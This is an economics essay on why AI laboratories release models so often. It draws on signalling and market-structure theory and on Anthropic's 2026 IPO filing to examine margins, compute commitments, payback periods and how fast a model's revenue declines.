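An expensive launch can also signal quality through its cost, apart from any business the product itself takes from rivals. In *Advertising as Information* (1974), the economist Phillip Nelson asked why firms pay for advertisements that contain almost no information. When buyers can judge a product only by using it, a firm with a good product expects first-time buyers to come back, so each one is worth more to it than to a firm with a bad product. Heavy advertising is therefore evidence that a firm expects repeat sales, regardless of the advertisements' content.

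Paul Milgrom and John Roberts formalized this in *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality* (1986). In their model, a firm knows the quality of its new product but buyers do not. Spending convinces buyers only if a firm with a poor product would lose money by matching it, while a firm with a good product would still profit.

Suppose two AI laboratories, one with a strong model and one with a weak model, could each earn $200 million in the first month, before launch costs, by persuading customers that it has the best model. The weak laboratory's customers then find out that its model is poor and leave. The strong laboratory keeps its customers and earns another $700 million, for a total of $900 million. If a convincing launch costs $400 million, the strong laboratory makes $500 million, while the weak one would lose $200 million by copying it. Buyers can conclude that a laboratory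 willing to spend that much is strong.

Any cost between $200 million and $900 million would work, and the strong laboratory would like to spend as little above $200 million as it can. A low introductory price can convince buyers in the same way as advertising, because it loses money on the first sale and makes sense only for a company that expects customers to return. Milgrom and Roberts showed that a firm chooses the cheapest combination of advertising and low pricing.

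### How well signalling fits AI

Customers hardly need such signals, because they can try a model for a few dollars and read its scores on public tests. If they need only a day to find out that the weak laboratory's model is poor, it gains about $7 million from fooling them instead of $200 million. The strong laboratory then has to spend only a little over $7 million to prove itself, so a launch costing hundreds of millions would be far too expensive as a signal.

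A signal also fails if the audience cannot see what it cost. Companies rarely publish the cost of a model, and Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5's final training run range from $130 million to $1.2 billion. In the example, the weak laboratory could afford to copy a release at the low figure, and the strong laboratory could not justify one at the high figure.

Investors can test today's model, as customers can, but the value of their investment depends on models that do not exist yet. A company's record of releases is useful evidence about those models, because a weak company cannot keep producing better ones on schedule. Investors are persuaded by the improvement, and the spending matters only because improvement is expensive. Researchers choosing an employer have a similar problem because they cannot see from outside how much computing power they would have. A government choosing a long-term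 supplier can run its own tests, but it also has to guess which company will still be ahead in three years.

Fundraising can also make an expensive launch a less reliable signal of a laboratory's strength. If a convincing launch would help the weak laboratory raise money on terms worth an extra $500 million, its gain from copying rises to $700 million, and a $400 million launch no longer distinguishes it from the strong laboratory. The laboratories that most need money have the strongest reason to look better than they are, so investors should give less weight to an expensive launch by a company that is about to raise funds.

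*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) also covers the launch of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that matched the leading models and cost about as much to use. Share prices then fell most at other Chinese laboratories. This looks more like investors expecting Moonshot to take business from its closest competitors than like investors changing their view of the whole industry.

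### Attention and reassurance

A company that only wants people to know its product exists does not need to spend heavily, because an inexpensive update with a new version number can get into the news as easily as a new base model. In the signalling example, a release that costs less than $200 million is not a credible signal, because the weak laboratory could profitably do the same. The frequent small updates between base models are therefore better explained as publicity or ordinary improvements than as signals. The publicity is brief, since some company launches a flagship about every eight days.

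Free access is a more direct way to advertise, and Sevilla and colleagues regard it as OpenAI's main one. It also makes signals of quality less necessary, because people who have used the product can judge it for themselves.

Launches can also reassure customers who are thinking of leaving. Suppose a software firm could gain $100,000 a month by moving to a rival's better model, but would have to spend $300,000 on testing and rewriting to switch. It should leave only if it expects its current supplier to take more than three months to catch up. A supplier with a new model due in two months would therefore keep the customer. The release may be worth its cost even if it brings in no new business. This differs from signalling because the customer wants the next model itself, and the supplier's record of past releases is a reason to expect it.

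The reassurance of regular launches keeps a customer only if switching is expensive. If switching cost only $30,000, the customer would leave rather than wait more than nine days, however regular its supplier's launches were. *Up the Stack* describes today's models as fairly interchangeable and cheap to switch between, but predicts that switching will become harder if AI companies sell more finished products built on their models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* notes that customers also buy tools, computing capacity and contractual guarantees, which a rival cannot match with a good model alone.

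*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models another source of loyalty. A business that runs one family of models learns how to adapt them, so the next model in the family costs less to adopt. The study holds the quality of the underlying models fixed, so its results don't directly cover the pace of releases. But an early launch that wins customers is worth more than its first few months of sales if experience with the model makes those customers cheaper to keep.

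### Why spending grows with the market

John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) analyzes business stealing and advertising together. In some industries, technology fixes the cost of entry, such as the price of a small factory. As the market grows, more firms can cover that cost, and each ends up with a smaller share. In other industries, firms can spend more on research or advertising to make customers prefer their product. Sutton called these costs endogenous, meaning that competition among the firms determines how large they are. When such a market grows, the leaders spend more, which raises the cost of entry for newcomers.

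In a standard economic model, customers spend a fixed total S, and N equal companies compete by choosing how much to sell. Each earns a gross profit of S/N². If customers spend $90 billion a year and staying in the market costs each company $10 billion a year, three companies break even. If the market grows tenfold and the cost stays the same, there is room for nine.

Now suppose that companies can pay for better models, and that the cost rises in proportion to quality raised to the power β. The number of companies that break even, N, satisfies 2(N − 1)²/N = β, so it does not depend on the size of the market. If a model twice as good costs about six times as much to develop, β is about 2.7 and three companies break even. In the $900 billion market, there are still three, and each spends $100 billion. Growth in sales never makes the models easier to pay back, because the companies spend the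 extra profit on competing with each other.

Sutton tested the theory on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Industries that advertised heavily stayed concentrated even in large national markets, while concentration could fall much further with market size in industries that advertised little. Korinek and Vipra (2024) expect similar pressure toward concentration in AI because of the computing, data and skilled staff that a leading model needs.

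The AI market has become less concentrated so far. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of AI model prices, measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index was 4,558 in early 2023 and fell 54 percent over three years, to about 2,090. OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent, and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 percent within 18 months. The four largest companies still had 81 percent of the market, down from about 95 percent. Sutton's theory allows for this fall from near-monopoly if it stops while a few firms still dominate, but three years is too short to tell whether it will.

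Data from OpenRouter suggest a smaller group of leading developers. Zhang and colleagues found that only three developers held more than 5 percent of paid spending throughout the last year of their archived data. The company in first place changed eleven times, but Anthropic was first in 106 of 116 weeks.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, doubt that leading will be profitable even for the few companies that remain. AI laboratories buy from suppliers that each have a monopoly in their own market, and sell to customers who can switch immediately. In Sutton's account, leaders spend heavily because customers will pay more for a better product. If suppliers can raise their prices whenever customers pay more, a laboratory could lead and still lose much of the gain to the companies that sell it chips and computing.

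## What company accounts show about margins and training spending

Outsiders had only leaks and estimates for judging how much an AI laboratory keeps after paying for its computing until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. A week later it filed an amendment with results for July to September. Auditors have not yet checked the 2026 figures (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The figures cover the whole company, so they help in judging whether profit from inference can pay for research but give much less information about any single model.

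### Anthropic's first nine months of 2026

The table combines figures from the amended filing, most of them collected by the research firm Sacra (2026). The compute column includes training and experiments as well as inference. The first-quarter figures for compute and operating loss are the nine-month totals minus the later quarters.

| Period in 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating profit or loss |
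|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$0.6 billion |
| Nine months | $33.2 billion | $18.8 billion | $1.77 | −$1.3 billion |

In early 2025, Anthropic took in about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on compute, according to Lorica. Over the first nine months of that year, it spent $4.4 billion on compute and had $2.5 billion in revenue. A year later, revenue had grown thirteenfold and compute spending a little over fourfold. Even so, April to June was Anthropic's only profitable quarter of the last seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

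Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of compute rented under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 percent of revenue, the same share as in the second quarter. In July, SemiAnalysis had forecast a profit of $1 billion for the quarter, according to 许's Chinese news report on its research, *SemiAnalysis：Anthropic三季度利润将突破10亿美元*.

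The expensive compute matters more for payback because it could recur whenever demand exceeds supply. If Anthropic had still earned $2.08 per dollar of compute in the third quarter, it would have spent about $1.7 billion less on compute for the same revenue. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's adjusted operating margin, which excludes charitable charges and share-based pay, fell from 19 to 15 percent. Staff costs fell slightly to $1.7 billion, so they did not cause the drop in margin.

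Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, cites TechCrunch's view that the dip is more likely temporary than lasting, since Anthropic plans to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. One quarter isn't enough to confirm that. Each extra dollar of revenue came with 32 cents of extra compute spending between the first and second quarters, and 80 cents between the second and third.

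Anthropic's incremental operating margin, the share of each additional dollar of revenue that becomes operating profit, was about 39 percent over the first two quarters. From the second quarter to the third, operating profit fell while revenue rose, and even without the donation charge the incremental margin was only about 8 percent. This undercuts a popular reading of the first filing. *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, by 许, summarises a discussion in which a SemiAnalysis analyst put the incremental margin at 40 percent and called that as good as a business can get.

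Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but $94 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing. Convertible notes are loans that investors can exchange for shares, so they become more valuable as the company does, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss. This $94 billion is unrelated to what models cost or earn. The company's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash.

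### Why one filing gives margins of both 65 and 85 percent

The 85 percent figure appears in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, and SemiAnalysis uses the same figure for the margin on inference. An 85 percent margin on nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion implies that serving customers cost about $5 billion, just over a quarter of the $18.8 billion compute bill.

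An 85 percent margin on Anthropic's first-half revenue of $16.3 billion would put the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, or 27 percent of the $8.9 billion it spent on compute in that period. That share seems low, but it fits the other published estimate. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of the compute spending went to serving customers.

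The remaining compute went mostly to research, because accountants classify a chip's time by what the company used it for. Time spent answering paying customers is a cost of revenue, while time the same chip spends on training jobs, failed experiments or tests of unfinished models is a research expense. Anthropic's programmers write most of their code with Claude, and the compute for that work probably also counts largely as research. A company developing much larger models than those it sells will therefore report a large research expense and a small cost of revenue, even if customers use its models heavily.

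Two costs explain most of the gap between the 85 and 65 percent margins. The first is the share of customer payments that Amazon, Microsoft and Google keep when they sell Claude through their cloud services. Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and records the partner's share as a sales and marketing expense, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The second is compute for people who use Claude without paying. The lower figures Nicolas described include one or both of these in the cost of revenue. Moving from 85 to 65 percent means reclassifying about $6.6 billion.

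To illustrate how much the choice of method matters, suppose a customer buys $100 of AI services through a cloud company, which keeps $25, and running the model costs $15. These numbers are hypothetical.

| How the AI company records the sale | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Gross margin | Left after both costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full payment as revenue, partner's cut under marketing | $100 | $15 | 85% | $60 |
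| Full payment as revenue, partner's cut in cost of revenue | $100 | $40 | 60% | $60 |
| Only what the partner passes on as revenue | $75 | $15 | 80% | $60 |

The company keeps $60 in every case. A payback calculation should subtract the partner's cut because the company pays it, like the cost of inference, only when it makes a sale. Free use can count as general advertising, but if a company opens a new flagship to free users to promote the launch, that use is part of the cost of the release.

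Other reported margins measure different things. SemiAnalysis also mentions a "compute margin" of 41 percent and an incremental gross margin near 90 percent, and 许 warns readers not to substitute one for another. The compute margin appears to be revenue less all compute, including training, since that calculation gives 42 percent for the third quarter and 45 percent for the first half. PitchBook (2026), writing before Anthropic published its accounts, estimated a second-quarter gross margin of about 44 percent. Using that estimate in a payback calculation would make Anthropic's models look about half as profitable as using an 85 percent margin would.

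### Whether gross profit covered the research bill

Anthropic made about $28.3 billion of gross profit in nine months, at an 85 percent margin. Its total compute spending, minus the $5 billion cost of revenue, was $13.8 billion, which covered research, free users and everything else. Gross profit was about twice that amount.

The lower margin changes this result less than it seems to. Counting free users' compute as a cost of revenue reduces gross profit, but it reduces the compute still to be subtracted by the same amount. Only the cloud partners' fees reduce the surplus. Anthropic's revenue exceeded its total compute spending, including training runs, by $14.4 billion under either method. If the whole $6.6 billion in dispute were fees, $7.8 billion would remain.

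Anthropic spent another $15.7 billion on staff, the partners' fees, marketing and the donation charge, which turned the surplus into the $1.3 billion operating loss. Inference profit easily covered the compute for research and nearly covered the rest of the company's spending as well.

Anthropic did so while using a larger share of its compute for research than Amodei's steady state assumes. In his example, half of a company's compute serves customers, compared with about a quarter at Anthropic. At his 67 percent margin, $5 billion of inference would have brought in $15 billion of revenue, which would not have covered the $18.8 billion compute bill. Anthropic could afford to spend this much on research because its margin on inference was much higher.

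These accounts don't give a payback period for a single model, because a quarter's research mostly serves models that are not yet on sale. The nearest available calculation compares earlier costs with later profit. Anthropic's compute outside the cost of revenue was about $6.5 billion in the first half of the year. If all of that is treated as the cost of the models sold in the third quarter, dividing it by that quarter's average monthly gross profit gives a company-wide payback period in months.

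The table does this at both margins. The second row adds the half-year's pay for all employees, which overstates research pay. This comes to about $3.7 billion if pay was the same in the first quarter as in the second. The last two columns count only sales growth since the second quarter, assuming revenue would have stayed level without new models.

| Cost to recover | All sales, 85% margin | All sales, 65% margin | Growth only, 85% margin | Growth only, 65% margin |
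|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6.5 billion, compute only | 1.4 months | 1.8 months | 4.2 months | 5.6 months |
| $10.2 billion, with all staff | 2.1 months | 2.8 months | 6.7 months | 8.7 months |

If all sales count, Anthropic recovered the cost of half a year of research compute in six to eight weeks, about as long as a flagship model lasts. A similar calculation in the study of GPT-5 gave ten months for OpenAI in 2025. But payback takes three times as long if only sales growth counts, and more than six times as long if that growth must also pay for staff at the lower margin. If sales would have shrunk without new models, the payback time falls between the all-sales and growth-only estimates. Uncertainty about the margin matters less than uncertainty about what customers would have done without new models.

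### OpenAI's accounts

Anthropic's expenses for the nine months were $34.5 billion, about what OpenAI spent in all of 2025. OpenAI's revenue that year was $13.07 billion, and its operating loss was $20.9 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A year later, Anthropic brought in two and a half times as much revenue on about the same spending.

OpenAI's gross profit covered only 29 percent of its research spending, including salaries. The comparable figure for Anthropic is hard to calculate, but it can't be much more than $19 billion, the total of all employees' pay and all compute spending outside the cost of revenue. Anthropic's gross profit was about 1.5 times that total at the 85 percent margin and 1.1 times at 65 percent.

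The comparison favors Anthropic because it uses different years for the two companies. In 2025, Anthropic could not have paid for its research either, because its compute bill alone far exceeded its revenue. A fairer comparison is the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI earned 47 cents for every dollar it spent on research and serving customers, according to figures Zitron reported. Anthropic earned 74 cents per dollar, with revenue of $4.7 billion and total expenses of $6.4 billion, which include marketing and administration. OpenAI has not published comparable accounts for the later quarters, in which Anthropic's revenue more than tripled.

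Much of the difference comes from what the two companies sell. About 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the nine months came from customers who pay by use, according to Sacra. SemiAnalysis estimated in July that subscriptions still provided more than 65 percent of OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter. A better model that people use more therefore raises Anthropic's revenue directly, but it may raise OpenAI's costs first because most ChatGPT users pay a flat fee or nothing.

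The companies also count revenue differently. When Microsoft sells $100 of OpenAI's models, OpenAI records only the $20 or so that it receives, whereas Anthropic records the full $100 when Amazon sells $100 of Claude. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) makes this one of its two main points about the filing. If the whole disputed $6.6 billion were partners' fees, Anthropic's nine-month revenue after fees would be $26.6 billion, and its gross margin on that revenue would be 81 percent. Comparing headline revenues therefore exaggerates Anthropic's lead, but the accounting difference is too small to explain the whole lead.

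### Smaller developers in China

MiniMax and Z.ai were much further than OpenAI from covering their research spending with gross profit. MiniMax's listing prospectus reported revenue of about $53 million for the first nine months of 2025, with a gross margin of about 23 percent and research spending of about $180 million. Z.ai reported revenue of about 191 million yuan ($27 million) for the first half of 2025, with a gross margin of 50 percent and research spending of about 1.6 billion yuan. Research spending was roughly 15 times gross profit at both companies, compared with 3.4 times at OpenAI that year.

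MiniMax made about $12 million in gross profit in nine months, which would not have covered the roughly $32 million it spent on final training runs over a largely overlapping year. This shortfall is harder to explain away than OpenAI's because the final runs were for models that MiniMax released, whereas a critic of the GPT-5 study can argue that most of OpenAI's research spending was for later models.

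The two companies' margins also measure different things. MiniMax earned most of its revenue from consumer apps, including a chatbot and a video generator, while Z.ai earned most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers. When the customer supplies the hardware, the cost of inference doesn't appear in the developer's accounts, and the gross margin mainly reflects the cost of the engineers who install the models. A 50 percent margin of that kind is weak evidence of the profit on each token.

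In March 2025 DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published an early estimate of the profit on tokens. It reported using an average of about 1,800 Nvidia H800 chips over one day to serve its V3 and R1 models, at a cost of $87,072, assuming $2 per chip per hour. If every token had sold at R1's full price, revenue would have been $562,027, a gross margin of 84.5 percent. DeepSeek called the figure theoretical because V3 was cheaper than R1, it gave night-time discounts, and its website and app were free. At the time, many people took it as a sign that leading American companies must be earning very large margins at their higher prices. Anthropic later reported about the same margin on real sales in its filing, but DeepSeek's day of traffic in 2025 is not evidence of what Anthropic's models cost to run in 2026.

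### Promises to pay for computing

Revenue from a laboratory's next release must cover committed future spending as well as past costs. By 2 November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. According to MarketWatch, $447.5 billion of this falls due before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027, and the rest by 2045.

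The $69.8 billion is about 1.8 times the third quarter's annualised compute spending. If Anthropic expensed all of it and compute still took 58 percent of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, revenue would have to reach about $120 billion over those twelve months. Sacra estimates that annualised revenue was $80 billion at the end of October. At the end of September, customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver, about 1.5 percent of what it has promised its suppliers.

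Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examined the seven large contracts in the first filing, worth $630 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70 percent of that amount and must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Other agreements are looser, and Cape Fear Advisors notes that those with SpaceX need only 90 days' notice to cancel. In the third quarter, when short-term contracts supplied about half of its compute, Anthropic paid extra, presumably in part for this kind of flexibility.

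Commitments like these change the cost of a release, which can make it either more or less likely to pay back. The imaginary company in the earlier examples would lose $0.2 billion on a $2 billion release that adds $1.8 billion of profit over six months. Suppose $1.2 billion of the cost is rent on chips that the company has already promised to pay for and could not use for anything else. Skipping the release would then save only $0.8 billion, so going ahead leaves the company $1 billion better off than if it skipped the release. Under the formula for the best interval between releases, this drop in avoidable cost shortens the interval from four months to two and a half.

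A shortage of chips has the opposite effect. A company in Anthropic's position in the third quarter would have to rent the chips for its training run at short-term prices. If those prices are 50 percent higher, the release costs $2.6 billion, the loss grows to $0.8 billion, and the best interval between releases lengthens to 4.6 months.

Fixed contracts also make an ageing model more expensive to keep. Normally, a company that loses $1 of sales at a 50 percent margin loses 50 cents in profit, because it no longer has to pay for the inference. If it has to pay for the chips anyway and has no other use for them, it loses the whole dollar. That doubles the profit lost to ageing and cuts the best interval between releases from four months to 2.8, even if the cost of a release stays the same. A company with spare committed capacity also has more reason to launch, because the training run is nearly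 free and a new model might fill the idle chips. Part of the pressure behind frequent releases may therefore come from contracts that a company signed a year or more earlier, based on a guess about demand.

Anthropic has so far been short of computing capacity. It could end up with too much if a disappointing model arrived at the same time as a large delivery of chips. The company could survive one such failure, because at the end of September it had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice its commitments for the next year. Suppliers also bear some of the risk. Dina reports that Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses if Anthropic defaults on a $63 billion lease, with deliveries from 2027.

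SemiAnalysis considers Anthropic's commitments manageable, partly because they are smaller relative to revenue than OpenAI's were. By its figures, OpenAI had promised $1.4 trillion when its annualised revenue was $20 billion, or 70 times its revenue. For Anthropic, SemiAnalysis compared $500 billion of commitments with $80 billion of revenue, a ratio of about 6. Using the fuller total of $895.4 billion raises the ratio to 11. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, would lower his valuation of Anthropic from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue failed to keep up. The commitments in the amended filing up to that date are about three quarters of his threshold, though Anthropic can sign more.

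A change in how Anthropic obtains its chips will make its later accounts harder to read. It spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026, because it rented almost everything. Tully describes a new approach in which Anthropic buys chips itself for data centres that other companies operate. A rented chip is an expense in the month the company uses it, but the cost of a purchased one is spread over several years. For a while, Anthropic's reported profit could rise because part of its compute cost will be recorded in later years. Anyone comparing revenue per dollar of compute between 2026 and 2028 will need to add the deferred cost back.

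### The figures that would settle the argument

Companies that report the same totals can have very different results from individual models. Suppose two companies each report $10 billion of gross profit and $8 billion of research spending in a year, and each released two models. At one company, each model cost $4 billion and earned $5 billion in gross profit. At the other, the first model cost $3 billion and earned $9 billion, and the second cost $5 billion and earned $1 billion. The second company would have been $4 billion better off without its second model, if it could have saved the full cost and lost no other sales.

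To tell them apart, an outsider would need the monthly revenue of each model, including its share of subscriptions. Anthropic has provided part of this information by disclosing how much of its revenue comes from models of different ages. One subscription fee covers several models, but a company could divide it among them in proportion to the computing each used for subscribers. This method would credit a model with more revenue simply because it costs more to run, so the company would have to publish the method along with the result.

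The next figure is the cost of serving each model, with free use and cloud partners' fees listed separately. An average margin is a poor substitute because, FutureSearch thinks, the newest models earn lower margins than older ones. If so, a flagship from a company with an 85 percent average margin could take noticeably longer to repay its cost than that average implies. The companies almost certainly know how many chip hours each model used, since their engineers schedule every job.

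Research is the hardest cost to divide among releases. A company could report chip hours and researchers' pay in three groups: pretraining each base model, post-training each release, and experiments that no single release required. Readers could then decide how much of the pretraining cost to charge to each release. The GPT-5 study had no such breakdown. Denain and Wu came closest with their estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai, but they had no revenue by model to compare with those estimates.

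Even if a company published all of this, its accounts would not show how much it would have sold without the release. Its managers could estimate that from periods when a new model was late, by measuring how quickly customers left the old one and whether they switched to a rival or to a cheaper product from the same company.

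## How quickly a model loses its earning power

More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models it had released within the previous six months, according to the company's prospectus. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, describes a company that must keep renewing its product to keep its customers, and must earn its costs back each time. Azhar, who disagrees with Kedrosky about payback, takes the same figure as a sign that new models set off Anthropic's growth.

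Older models bring in less than a fifth of revenue, so a model seems to have little time to repay its cost. But new models bring in billions of dollars within months of launch, as defenders of frequent releases would expect.

The six-month window is also long compared with Anthropic's release cycle. Anthropic replaces its flagship about every nine weeks, so the window usually covers the current flagship and the two before it. A model can still count as new four months after it has been replaced as the flagship.

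### What growth does to the figure

Rapid growth raises young models' share of revenue even if no customer switches. Suppose a company has 100 customers who each spend $1 million a month on its only model. Over the next six months it launches a second model, and 400 new customers sign up for that one and spend the same amount each. The new model now brings in $400 million of the company's $500 million a month, or 80 percent, although the old model still earns $100 million a month.

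If revenue grows by a factor of G in six months, with existing spending staying on old models and all the growth going to new ones, new models end up with 1 − 1/G of revenue. Anthropic's revenue rose 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters, from $4.7 billion to $17.0 billion, so growth alone could have given new models a 72 percent share.

However, growth can't fully explain why newer models brought in more than 80 percent of third-quarter revenue, because sales of older models also fell. The models on sale in the first quarter brought in all of that quarter's $4.7 billion. In the third quarter, models more than six months old brought in less than a fifth of $17.0 billion, or under $3.4 billion, a fall of at least 28 percent. The fall could be much larger, because the newer models' share could be well above 80 percent.

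| Share of revenue from models under six months old | Third-quarter revenue from older models | Change from the first quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $3.4 billion | −28% |
| 85% | $2.5 billion | −46% |
| 90% | $1.7 billion | −64% |

The first quarter is a low starting point, so the fall from each model's best month was probably steeper than the table shows. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, went on sale in February and was Anthropic's leading model until mid-April, while the company's sales were growing very fast.

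Zhang and colleagues found that a typical frontier version's share on OpenRouter halves in twelve weeks. At that rate, it would keep 22 percent of its share after six months, close to what Anthropic's older models kept. But a model's sales fall more slowly than its share when total revenue is growing. At the rate Anthropic's revenue grew in those two quarters, total revenue rises 1.8-fold in twelve weeks, so a model that loses half its share in that time still sells 90 percent as much as before.

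Young models' share of revenue would be much more informative if growth were slower. Revenue rose 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third, according to Nolan. Two quarters in a row at 47 percent would multiply revenue by about 2.2. If older models' sales stayed flat, young models would then make up only 54 percent of revenue. For young models' share to stay above 80 percent, older models' sales would have to fall by at least 57 percent in six months.

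Subscriptions, which provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, also raise the share of revenue that comes from new models. Subscribers often change models because the company changes the default. For example, Anthropic made Claude Opus 5 the default for its Max plan, which costs at least $100 a month, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. If all subscription revenue is counted as theirs, new models need to bring in only about three quarters of pay-per-use revenue to reach 80 percent of the total.

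### Customers who move and customers who leave

Suppose a model earns $100 million a month at its peak and $40 million a month six months later. The company still earns $100 million a month if the other $60 million has moved to its own next model, but only $40 million if it has moved to a rival. The old model's payback period is the same in both cases, and so is its contribution to the share of revenue from older models.

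Anthropic's customers mostly seem to have stayed and spent far more. Rijo reports that the company's net revenue retention was about 900 percent at the end of September 2026. Companies usually calculate this by dividing what their customers from a year earlier spend now by what they spent then, counting anyone who left as zero. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If the measure covers all of its customers, those same customers spent about $12.4 billion in the same quarter a year later, or nearly three quarters of Anthropic's revenue that quarter.

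Those customers can't have spent most of that money on the models they were using a year earlier, because models more than six months old bring in less than a fifth of revenue. They must have moved existing work to newer models or started new work on them. Moving existing work reduces what the older models earn, but starting new work doesn't have to. A bank might build ten new programs on the latest model and leave its claims software on the model it first tested, which would go on earning the same amount.

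Net revenue retention can also be high when many customers leave. If nine of ten equal customers leave and the tenth multiplies its spending by 90, retention is still 900 percent. Anthropic's gain probably didn't come from a handful of buyers, since the company had more than 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year, but the number of customers who left is unknown.

On OpenRouter, by contrast, where switching is easy, rivals' newer models took about four fifths of the share that an ageing version lost. Anthropic's figure covers its own customers, many of them large companies. Most of the market probably lies between these two cases.

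OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how a release can raise sales without bringing in many new customers. OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35 percent so far in the third quarter, to more than $40 billion, according to a press report that Willison quotes. The report credited the July launch of GPT-5.6 after a slow start to the year. The rise is worth about $0.9 billion a month, but the share of American businesses paying OpenAI rose only 0.23 percentage points in July, to 39.7 percent, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Most of the extra money must have come from existing business customers, individual subscribers or customers outside the United States. Some of it would have come without the launch, because OpenAI was already growing.

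Anthropic's slower third quarter could mean that customers had begun to leave. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, calls the reason for the slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances. Mowshowitz mainly blames Anthropic's models becoming less competitive with OpenAI's, but also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. A seasonal dip would reverse by itself, but falling behind rivals would shorten the earning life of every model Anthropic had on sale.

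### Which models businesses buy

Ramp, a payments company, publishes the most detailed public figures on spending by model, based on billing data from 70,000 American businesses that use its cards. The sample probably leans toward smaller and younger firms. It probably also misses companies that buy Claude through Amazon or Google, because their bills from those providers would show only the provider's name.

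In July 2026, 28.0 percent of these businesses' spending on Anthropic went to Claude Opus 4.8, according to the breakdown Willison reproduces. Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper mid-range model, came second with 8.3 percent, and Fable 5 was third. The top three therefore accounted for less than 45 percent, and the rest went to many other models and products.

Anthropic launched Opus 5 on 24 July, when Opus 4.8 was two months old (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*). Opus 5 was on sale for only the last eight days of the month, so the July figures are almost no use for judging how fast customers left Opus 4.8. If spending was even through the month, Opus 4.8's 28 percent share could mean that it held steady throughout, or that it had 38 percent until 23 July and nothing afterwards.

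Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable public model at the time, started slowly. Its share of Ramp customers' Anthropic spending had reached 11 percent by late August and then stalled, according to Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026). By then it had been on sale for about eight weeks, because Anthropic had suspended it for most of June. Fable 5.1 replaced it a week later. If all of Anthropic's customers had divided their spending as Ramp's did, Fable 5 would have brought in about $0.6 billion of the company's roughly $5.7 billion in monthly revenue at that peak.

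Fable's price held it back. It cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 5 came close to it at half the price. Mowshowitz also points to Fable's data retention rules, which would put off companies that cannot let a supplier keep copies of their documents. Opus 5 doesn't retain data, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

Among Ramp's customers, Fable 5 made up only a small share of its maker's sales the whole time it was the flagship, while cheaper models made up most of them. This doesn't fit the usual picture, in which a new flagship takes over its maker's sales until the next one arrives. A company could still recover a flagship's cost if the research behind it also improved the cheaper models. But counting all of the company's sales as the flagship's income, as the study of GPT-5 did for OpenAI, would greatly overstate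 the income of a model like Fable 5.

According to the Financial Times, quoted in Fortune, a lasting shift away from the newest models could radically change the business of companies that spend most of their development money on training ever larger ones. Two months of data from one payments company can't establish a lasting shift. Businesses may need longer to adopt an expensive model, in which case eight weeks as the newest model is too short.

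### Price cuts

A model can lose earning power while keeping all its customers if its maker has to charge them less. According to Anthropic's amended prospectus, price cuts that came with new model versions and discounts in contracts reduced the growth in revenue between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown 52 percent instead of 47, to $17.6 billion. Nolan thinks competitors' price cuts may have caused this reduction.

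The net loss was probably smaller than $600 million, because lower prices usually lead customers to use more, and the extra use appears elsewhere in the accounts as growth. The figure may also omit revenue lost when customers move from Fable 5 to Opus 5, since they then pay half as much per token even though neither model's price has changed.

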